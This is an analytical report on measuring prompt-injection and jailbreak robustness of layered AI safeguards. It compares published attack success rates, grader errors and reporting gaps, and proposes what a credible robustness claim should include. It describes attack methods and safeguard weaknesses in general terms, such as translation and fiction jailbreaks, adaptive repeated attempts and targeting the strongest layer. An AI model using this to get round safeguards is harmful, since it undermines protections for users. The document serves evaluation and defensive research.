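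Results for models that were easier to fool are more informative about auto mode. With auto mode, the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Claude Mythos 5. This is strong evidence that auto mode stops these attacks, but the probes are trained on a model's internal representations, so the Opus 5 probes may behave differently.

Anthropic also states that the probes and the classifier "fail independently", because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. This is reasonable, and similar to the usual argument for stacking layers that work differently. But the card gives results only for no safeguards and for both layers together, so readers can't tell from it whether the layers do fail independently.

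The Opus 4.8 card comes closest to testing one layer without the other. With the safeguards deployed in May, which were probably the probes alone, attacks broke 5 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 4.8 used extended reasoning. Adding auto mode reduced that to 1. Without extended reasoning, the count rose from 0 to 1 with auto mode. These numbers are too small to show whether the two layers miss the same attacks.

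Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic didn't include probes without auto mode in the Opus 5 comparison, so neither the result of 11 broken scenarios nor the result of zero applies to users with that setup. The card's prompt injection section also doesn't give a false refusal rate for auto mode.

### Do the outer layers stop a persistent attacker?

Anthropic ran the same attacker against the same model with and without its outer safeguards. The table shows the factor by which the safeguards reduced the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts. Each factor is the figure without safeguards divided by the figure with them, so a factor below 1 means that attackers did better with the safeguards on. All rows show results with extended reasoning.

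| Model and setting | ASR per attempt | Factor | Scenarios broken | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% → 9.7% | 1.8 | 11 → 8 of 14 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% → 5.11% | 1.4 | 7 → 8 of 14 | 0.9 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% → 0.25% | 2.2 | 1 → 1 of 14 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% → 2.09% | 3.4 | 23 → 15 of 40 | 1.5 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% → 0.18% | 3.1 | 13 → 4 of 40 | 3.3 |
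| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% → 0.41% | 1.1 | 8 → 11 of 40 | 0.7 |

The cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 label the first pair of rates "1 attempt". The Opus 5 card lists the same 7.03% for Opus 4.8 as the share of all attempts that succeeded, so these rates are averages over 200 attempts per scenario. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts would probably have a lower success rate than this average on the first attempt.

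The safeguards usually help less as an attacker makes more attempts. In computer use, they cut the per-attempt success rate against Opus 4.6 almost in half, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios, compared with 78.6% without safeguards. Repeated attempts should have this effect. If each attempt on a scenario succeeds 18% of the time, a layer that cuts the rate to 6% only makes the attacker try a few more times, and at least one of 200 attempts is still practically certain to succeed. If each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, the same threefold cut lowers the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 63% to 28%.

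That probably explains why the factor held up for Opus 5 in coding, where the model alone resisted most attempts, but not for Opus 4.8. It also explains the one broken computer-use scenario, which was weak enough for attacks to succeed with or without the outer layer. A modest outer layer therefore helps a strong model more than a weak one, at least against an attacker who keeps trying.

The computer-use results differ between cards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic compares three models, each with and without extended reasoning, and the safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios in all six comparisons. In the Opus 4.8 card, the number of broken scenarios rose with safeguards in five of eight such comparisons and stayed the same in the other three.

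Anthropic reports no statistically significant change at 200 attempts, and traces one of the increases to a scenario where the attacker went from no successes to one. Chance could easily explain any single increase. But if the safeguards had given much protection against 200 attempts, some of the eight comparisons should have shown it. The two cards cover different models, and the safeguards may also have changed between them, so readers can't tell from the cards why the results differ.

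Dividing the attack success rate with safeguards by the rate without them also shows roughly what share of the attacks that beat the model get past the outer layers too. This share is the second factor in the chain rule, which composition estimates usually lack. In coding, it was about 30% for Opus 4.8 and 91% for Mythos 5, so a bypass rate measured for the probes around one model would be a poor guide to how much they help around another. Anthropic doesn't publish how often the probes miss attacks in general, so it is unknown whether the probes and the model tend to miss the same attacks.

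All of these factors are probably optimistic. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't report training it against the probes. The probes would probably stop a smaller share of attacks developed directly against them.

### Zeros that disappeared

Anthropic's system cards contain several earlier attack success rates of zero, but stronger attackers later overturned some of them. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in the original computer-use test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Because the test could no longer distinguish between models, Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against the same model without safeguards, the new attacker succeeded in 28% of attempts and broke 11 of the 14 scenarios.

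In the browser, too, Anthropic's automated attacker had near-zero success rates against Opus 4.8. The company therefore brought in the professional testers, whose attacks succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios when the model ran without safeguards.

In coding, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 0% after 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade on Opus 4.6 and other past models, and it succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8. This example is harder to interpret because the model changed too, and Opus 4.8 may be easier to attack than Opus 4.6.

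Replacing a test once every model passes it is good practice, and it is why these reversals are public. It also means that some of the next set of attacks could succeed in the browser test that Opus 5 passed with auto mode. Nobody knows how many would, but attacks designed for Opus 4.7 are unlikely to be the strongest that skilled testers could devise against Opus 5 with auto mode.

### Safeguards change between versions

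An attack success rate published "with safeguards" applies only to the version of the safeguards that was tested. In a post on browser defenses, Anthropic gives three attack success rates for each of four models in its Chrome extension. For Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so the old safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Sonnet 4.5, the three rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

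The attacker in that test combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, which is sensible for measuring the model's resistance but leaves out cases in which an agent never opens the malicious page.

A newer version of the safeguards isn't always stricter. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic compares the safeguards released with Opus 4.5 with an updated set on 389 browser scenarios. The update raised the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 1 to 3 for Opus 4.6, from 4 to 6 for Opus 4.5 and from 6 to 8 for Sonnet 4.5, but it made false positives in real use 15 times less common.

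That is probably worthwhile for most users. But Anthropic gives only the ratio, and a fall from 15% to 1% would matter far more to a customer than a fall from 0.15% to 0.01%. Anthropic also leaves out the false positive rate, so a reader can't compare these safeguards with another developer's at the same rate of false positives.

### Comparing developers

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. OpenAI reports a robustness score, where higher is better, unlike Anthropic's attack success rates. A good score shows that the model handles attacks OpenAI already knew about, on one of the routes an attacker could use.

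The 31.5% in VentureBeat's headline is the per-attempt attack success rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, a configuration that Claude Cowork users never get. With the safeguards in use at the time, the rate was 0.5%. Developers who publish hard tests of a model without safeguards risk headlines like this, which they could avoid by publishing only easy tests. A worse number in a card can therefore reflect a harder test.

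Google DeepMind's main results for Gemini 4 Argon, from the agent-swarm study by Kurakin and colleagues, also leave out the outer protections.

The Gray Swan benchmark does put several developers' models through the same attacks. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, as Anthropic reports them:

| Model | Developer | ASR at 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
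| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better. The source of the attacks is a bigger concern. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants wrote the attacks while testing them directly on that model. A model used this way is likely to look weaker than one the contestants never saw.

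The gap between 2.0% and 20.0% is still large enough to be good evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the benchmark can't rank the finished products, because it either leaves out their outer layers or doesn't identify them.

Anthropic's results for its newer models have much the same coverage. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls the model more resistant to prompt injection. Most of the tests of the smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October, left out the additional production safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku 5.5 did worse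 than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through the graphical interface.

### Why the public competition gives different numbers

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time overall, and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The lowest rate equals Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the two figures are hardly comparable.

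The competition's success rate counts every attempt, including the first tries of people still learning how the task worked. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already succeeded against several models. A 0.5% attack success rate across all attempts is therefore less impressive than the same rate across preselected attacks. However, the competition's participants could see how the target responded and revise their text, while the benchmark replays its attacks unchanged.

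The competition's rates are also measured per attempt, so they can't be compared with the number of scenarios broken in Anthropic's coding test. The rates depend partly on who attacked each model and when the attackers gave up.

The competition's concealment rule lowers the rates further, because in most scenarios an attack didn't count if the agent's final reply revealed it. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks only whether the injection succeeded.

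### Which figures describe a product?

Anthropic's browser result with auto mode is an end-to-end measurement because it covers the model and both outer layers in a product that people use. However, the measurement is static and applies only to users who have auto mode on. The coding and computer-use results with probes involve a more persistent attacker, but they leave out the classifier that checks tool calls.

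Google has one small result that tests a deployed service against an adaptive attacker. In that test, Kurakin and colleagues' attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The Gray Swan benchmark, the main results of the agent-swarm study and Anthropic's figures without safeguards all describe models rather than deployed services. An application developer who builds on one of these models can use those figures to estimate how one layer will perform, but has to test the rest of the stack separately.

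Anthropic has also had people attack its models live. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty in which experts attacked 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Anthropic left its product safeguards off and describes the results as a lower bound on the robustness of the deployed systems. That is plausible, though the safeguards made no measurable difference against a persistent attacker in the Opus 4.8 card's computer-use test. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published that model's card. Running it with auto mode on would show how well the full product resists skilled attackers who can adapt to it.

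## What should a credible claim about the whole stack report?

A developer who publishes a robustness figure could save readers much of this investigation by listing facts about the test beside it. The list should include any fact whose omission can change the conclusion. For most of the items below, researchers have measured a case where the omission changed the conclusion.

### The grader

An attack success rate counts whatever the grader labels a success, so a new grader can change the rate even if the stack stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models with 50 harmful requests and graded the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored how risky each reply was. A language model used a rubric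 to judge whether each reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

One method translates the request into a language that is rare online, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by the keyword check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric, which made it the best of the eight methods under two graders and the worst under the third. The researchers read the 50 replies that the classifier's procedure had selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker.

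The rubric was sometimes more lenient than the classifier. A method that hides the request inside layers of fiction had a success rate of 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by the rubric. Some of these gaps may come from how each procedure chose among several replies to the same request. The language model that applied the rubric had also written the prompts for a persuasion method, which scored 100% against Vicuna by the rubric and 18% by the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues can't tell whether this double role inflated the score, but they recommend disclosing any such overlap.

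A language-model grader can also give different labels to the same attack when it is run twice. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the researchers fixed the grader's version, used its least random setting, and compared 6,474 pairs of calls with identical prompts. In 4.7% of the pairs, one call labeled the attack a success and the other a failure. This inconsistency hardly matters when comparing a guard model that lets through 3% of attacks with an undefended model that lets through 74%, but it could change the ranking of most of the other layers, which differed by only a few points. The researchers therefore graded each distinct reply five times, took the majority label, and reused it wherever the same text recurred.

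Majority voting makes a grader's labels repeatable but doesn't make them correct. On 341 replies where the grader's five votes split, a person who didn't know its verdict agreed with the majority 56% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The same grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies. A second grader, from a different developer, judged all 240 and labeled 167 of them successful attacks. Counting the unjudged replies as failures would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every layer except the guard model.

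Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how a grader's errors distort a rate. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes, then

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a grader recognizes 80% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If attacks truly succeed 70% of the time against the undefended model and 1% of the time against the full stack, the tester will report 57.5% and 5.75%. The reduction will look tenfold when it is really seventyfold. A grader that misses many successes and rarely raises a false alarm would instead make the stack look better than it is.

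A claim should define success, name the grader and its version, give the grader's false positive and false negative rates against human labels, and explain what the tester did with unjudged replies.

### Actions that a layer refers to a person

Some layers can refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. In Yang's test of layers that check an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while each of the other layers referred between 2 and 17. Yang found that five conclusions depended on whether a referral counts as a catch.

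| Conclusion | Referral counts as caught | Referral counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its failure correlation (φ) with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge (other judge pairs: 1.21 to 1.32) | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Dangerous actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

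Counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better every time. Judged by its own miss rate, it was the best judge by a wide margin when referrals counted as catches, but an ordinary one when they didn't. Which count is right depends on whether someone reviews the referrals and how well, and Yang had no data on that.

For an email assistant, a referral is usually a confirmation box shown to the user. Most users would notice if the assistant tried to send a resignation letter, but they might well approve a message that forwards an invoice to a plausible address, especially if the assistant asks them to confirm something every few minutes. A developer should report the attack success rate twice, counting referrals as blocked attacks and then as successful ones, along with how often the assistant asks for confirmation during ordinary work. Testing what share of users approve a malicious action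 would show which rate is closer to the truth.

### Which model answered

A provider may answer a tester's request with a different model from the one requested. In Yang's test, an older Opus answered 50 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the substitution was the response field that names the model used. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so anyone comparing Opus across the two collections would partly have been comparing two different models.

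Yang had planned to keep only the batches answered by the most common version. This would have left only about half of the dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the data, split the Opus results by version, and disclosed the change of plan. The model name in a configuration file may also not identify the version that answers. All 1,638 of Yang's requests to a general DeepSeek name went to one version that couldn't be identified from the name.

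Recording the judge's model version isn't enough. Yang had two sets of verdicts recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6 but collected with different instructions and batch sizes. The judge raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one set and on 76 in the other. Yang couldn't verify the version used for the older set, so an unrecorded model switch may explain some of the difference.

The information a layer receives in a test can matter just as much. Yang's test cases came with descriptions written by people, and some of these revealed the answer. A DeepSeek judge missed none of the 87 dangerous actions in one collection when it could read the descriptions and 7 when it could not, counting referrals as misses. A deployed judge gets no such hints, so a claim should list what each layer received in the test, along with the served version for every call.

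### Repeated runs

A third run of the jailbreak researchers' search on Llama-2 overturned what the first two had suggested about safeguards failing together. On Vicuna, the third run moved five pairs of safeguards from just below the undefended control to just above it, though none by enough to matter. A developer who stopped after two runs would have had a clear result and no way to know it was unstable.

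Repeated runs differ even with random sampling switched off. In one such test, the researchers sent 700 prompts through the same safeguards again, and 6.3% of the replies changed. They attribute this to the way the software groups requests for processing, which can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Testers should decide before they start how to combine the runs. If they calculate a p-value for each of three runs and report the smallest, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The jailbreak researchers instead ran one test on the combined data and also published the separate results.

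Even basic reporting of uncertainty is rare. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nguyen and colleagues ran their full experiment only once, so they present their differences as descriptive. They also point out that 100 replies to the same request within one run don't count as repeated runs, because every reply depends on the same setup.

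### Where the threshold came from

Many defense layers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which each one blocks. The jailbreak researchers' middle-layer probe, set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of one set of harmless requests and 15% of another.

The companion probe, which reads an earlier layer of the model, suggests one reason. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.64 at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but 0.87 at separating two collections of harmless text from each other. It was largely detecting the kind of text, so a threshold chosen on one kind would not suit another.

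An input classifier calibrated on newsletters and meeting notes could raise false alarms in an accounts department, where honest emails are full of instructions to pay people. The customer could loosen the threshold to stop the false alarms, but this would let more attacks through, and the published attack success rate would no longer apply. The developer should therefore state which text they used to set the threshold, and measure false refusals and attack success at the same setting.

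### The comparison with no defense

An attack success rate behind a stack means little without the rate for the same attack on the unprotected model. The comparison also has to be fair. On Llama-2, the jailbreak researchers' search succeeded on 15% of behaviors with no safeguard and on 50% behind a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. A naive reader would conclude that the safeguard more than tripled the attack's success rate.

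The comparison was uneven, however, because each search against a safeguard started from the prompts found without one and continued to improve them. To check, the researchers ran the prompts from the majority-vote search with and without the safeguard. The prompts succeeded 53% of the time with it and 42% without it. Most of the apparent harm came from better prompts, and the remaining gap could be chance (p = 0.09). A tester can avoid this error by searching against the undefended model with the same total budget and replaying the finished attacks with the defenses off.

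The tester should also try the plain request as many times as the attack. Llama-2 refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' harmful requests when each was sent once. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times, at the software's default level of randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of them by the rubric, and to about 42% by an informal human check. A jailbreak method that reached 50% with 100 attempts would have done no better than repeating the plain request. For an email assistant, the tester would plant the bare instruction, with no persuasive wording, and resend it as often as the optimized attack.

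### The rest of the list

The other items need less explanation, because most of the evidence for them has come up already.

- The exact configuration, including the version, settings and position of every layer. Anthropic's old browser safeguards stopped few attacks on Opus 4.5, and the improved version stopped most of them. The order of the layers can matter too, although researchers have yet to measure its effect separately.
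- What the attacker knew and what feedback they got. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted far less often once Google DeepMind's attacker could reuse what it had learned in other scenarios.
- The families of attack. The guard model in the jailbreak study looked nearly unbeatable until the researchers tried a second kind of search.
- Success rates at several budgets. Against Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for a method that keeps rewriting the request and 32% for the fiction method. When they allowed each method five replies per request, and cut the rewriting method's separate searches from five to one, the rates were 16% and 66%.
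- The number of scenarios, with intervals based on it. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Sonnet 4.5, what was probably a single scenario made the safeguards seem to help attackers.
- The result with each layer removed in turn. Without the guard model, the other six layers of the seven-layer stack let through more than half of the attacks.
- False refusals, measured on the assembled stack. The seven-layer stack refused some harmless requests that had passed every layer separately.
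- Failed searches, described as such. Against the seven-layer stack on Llama-2, the jailbreak researchers had no successes in 300 attempts. They reported "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" and declined to call it a measured zero.
- An expiry condition. A claim should lapse when the developer changes a model, prompt, threshold or tool, and when a stronger attack appears. Opus 4.5's perfect result in one computer-use test lasted only until Gray Swan built a better attacker.

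### What government guidance asks for

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers who want to stop their users from misusing a model. Developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim.

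These steps cover the configuration, the attacker and the expiry condition. They also add a requirement stated in advance, which the list so far lacks. Without one, a developer who measures a 9% attack success rate can decide afterwards that 9% is acceptable. UK AISI also wants third parties to collect the evidence or assess it.

The steps are less strict about the tests themselves. Acceptable evidence includes attacks on individual safeguards and runs on existing datasets, so a developer could complete all five steps with little more than a composition estimate. The steps also don't cover grader errors, served model versions or false refusals.

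*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) is more specific about the attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this worked example, the people hired to attack the model must have at least the access and resources that the developer expects of novice misusers. Each of them gets a separate curve relating the harmful requests they got answered to the time they spent. These curves show whether one skilled person got most of the answers, which an average would hide.

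*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. The agents ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Attacks written for the email and calendar tasks also worked in the travel, chat and banking tasks. When CAISI tried five harmful goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

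A credible claim should also report results for each harmful goal, as CAISI recommends, because the consequences differ greatly. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. If attacks often achieve the first goal and seldom the second, the average success rate won't show how likely either is.

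CAISI's four recommendations cover adaptive attacks, repeated attempts, results by goal and maintaining the test. CAISI made the last one because its staff had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before they could rely on them. The recommendations don't cover testing with layers removed, false refusals or confidence intervals, so a developer who followed both institutes' advice would still leave out several items that have changed results.

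### A weak claim and a full one

Suppose a company sells an email assistant with three layers. A classifier reads each incoming email, ordinary code marks the email text as untrusted before the main model reads it, and a judge checks each action the model proposes. Everything in this example, including the numbers, is invented. The company's first version of its claim is short:

> Three independent layers protect our assistant. The classifier stops 92% of prompt injections, marking the text stops 90%, and the judge stops 95%. Together they stop 99.96%.

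A buyer can infer very little from a 99.96% block rate calculated by multiplying the layers' miss rates (8% × 10% × 5% = 0.04%). If the company measured all three layers on the same attacks, the stack's true miss rate on those attacks could be anywhere from zero to 5%, the miss rate of its best layer. If it used different attacks for each layer, even the 5% limit doesn't hold. The figure also doesn't account for attackers who adapt or try more than once.

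After a proper test of the same product, the company could write this instead:

> Between 1 and 12 September 2026, we attacked version 3.2 of the assistant as customers receive it. Our attack program used knowledge of how each layer works and feedback after every attempt on which layer had stopped it. Within 100 attempts, it reached its goal in 9.0% of 200 scenarios (95% interval 5.8% to 13.8%). The interval extends above the 10% limit we set in July, so this test does not establish that we meet it. Results for the full stack are averages of three runs with different random seeds, which succeeded in 15, 18 and 21 scenarios within 100 attempts. The classifier reads the raw email, and the judge sees only the user's request and the proposed action. We logged the served version of every model and repeated the runs in which the provider had substituted another. A program checks the assistant's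 log for the attacker's exact action. A person read every run in which the assistant contacted an outside address and reached the same result as the program each time. This claim expires on 1 March 2027, or sooner if we change a model, prompt, threshold or tool, or if a new kind of attack appears.

The detailed results would follow in a table.

| Test (invented numbers) | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
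| Adapted attack, 1 attempt | 2 of 200 scenarios (1.0%) | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Adapted attack, 10 attempts | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 1.7% to 7.0% |
| Adapted attack, 100 attempts | 18 of 200 (9.0%) | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| Same, confirmation boxes count as misses | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 11.1% to 21.2% |
| Same, goal is to leak mail to an outsider | 5 of 100 (5.0%) | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| Same, goal is to write in the user's name | 13 of 100 (13.0%) | 7.8% to 21.0% |
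| Four professional testers, 30 hours each | 6 of 50 (12.0%) | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| 1,000 published attacks, replayed once | None found in 200 | Up to 1.5% |
| 100 attempts, all three layers off | 142 of 200 (71.0%) | 64.4% to 76.8% |
| 100 attempts, classifier off | 24 of 200 (12.0%) | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| 100 attempts, marking off | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 100 attempts, judge off | 88 of 200 (44.0%) | 37.3% to 50.9% |
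| Ordinary requests wrongly blocked | 26 of 2,000 (1.3%) | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| Harmless emails with instructions, wrongly blocked | 33 of 300 (11.0%) | 7.9% to 15.0% |

The two claims use different units, so the 0.04% should be compared with the 1.0% for a single attempt, which is 25 times as high. Even the lower end of the interval is about seven times 0.04%. If each attempt had an independent 0.04% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would break about 4% of scenarios, less than half the measured share.

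A buyer can use the full claim to plan. An attacker who rehearses on their own account, with feedback as good as the program's, could probably prepare a working email for about one scenario in eleven (9%). If the buyer's staff approve confirmation boxes without reading them, the figure is closer to one in six. Human testers reached 12%, so the buyer shouldn't treat 9% as a ceiling. An accounts department should expect a false refusal rate closer to 11% than to 1.3%.

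The tests with layers removed show that the judge provides most of the protection. Turning off the classifier or the marking raised this attacker's success rate only slightly, and the increases could be chance. The classifier may still be worth keeping because it can stop crude attacks with little compute, but the buyer should ask what happens if the company replaces the model behind the judge.

Even in the full claim, none of the figures apply if the buyer connects the assistant to a payment system, because no scenario involved payments. The claim also doesn't set an upper limit on what a better attack program would achieve.

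### Cost and secrecy

An obvious objection is that this testing is expensive. The hypothetical test takes up to 60,000 runs of the assistant for the main attack and up to 80,000 more for the tests with layers turned off, though the real total would be lower because attacks that succeed early end sooner. At an assumed price of five cents per run, the runs cost at most $7,000, and the test also takes 120 hours of skilled human work. A longer task with an expensive model could cost many times more. A large company can afford this for each major release, but a team of five that changes its prompts every week can't afford it for each change.

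A smaller team can still learn a lot from two cheap runs on the undefended model, one with the attack and one with harmless requests. The jailbreak researchers recommend doing these before anything else. If the attack rarely succeeds, or the model already refuses most of the harmless requests, the full test would be uninformative and the team should change the scenarios first.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyzes the same public competition as Dziemian and colleagues. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A team that replays published attacks should therefore prefer those that worked on the more robust models. CAISI has publicly released its improved version of AgentDojo, and UK AISI offers a template of questions for evaluating safeguards.

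A short adaptive attack is probably more informative than a long replay. In the jailbreak study, the second attack exposed the guard model's weakness using a small fraction of the main search's budget. A small team could run 20 adapted attempts in each of 50 scenarios, with and without the whole stack, for 2,000 runs in total. If no attack beats the stack, the team can report that it found none within 20 attempts and that up to 5.8% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable at that budget. This claim is modest, but it is better evidence than a figure obtained by multiplying three rates.

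Another objection is that a full report would help attackers. Most of the list carries little risk, since success counts, intervals, grader errors and false refusal rates don't help anyone write a better email. The texts of successful attacks, the exact thresholds and the results with layers removed are more useful to an attacker. In the invented example, attackers could learn from the results with layers removed that they should focus on the judge.

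UK AISI allows developers to withhold some details from some parties. They can give the full justification to relevant third parties and publish a redacted version. But secrecy offers limited protection against an attacker who can see which layer blocks each attempt, so a developer whose result depends on secrecy should say so in the claim. The company in the example could publish everything except the three rows with a single layer turned off, and have an outside tester confirm those three.
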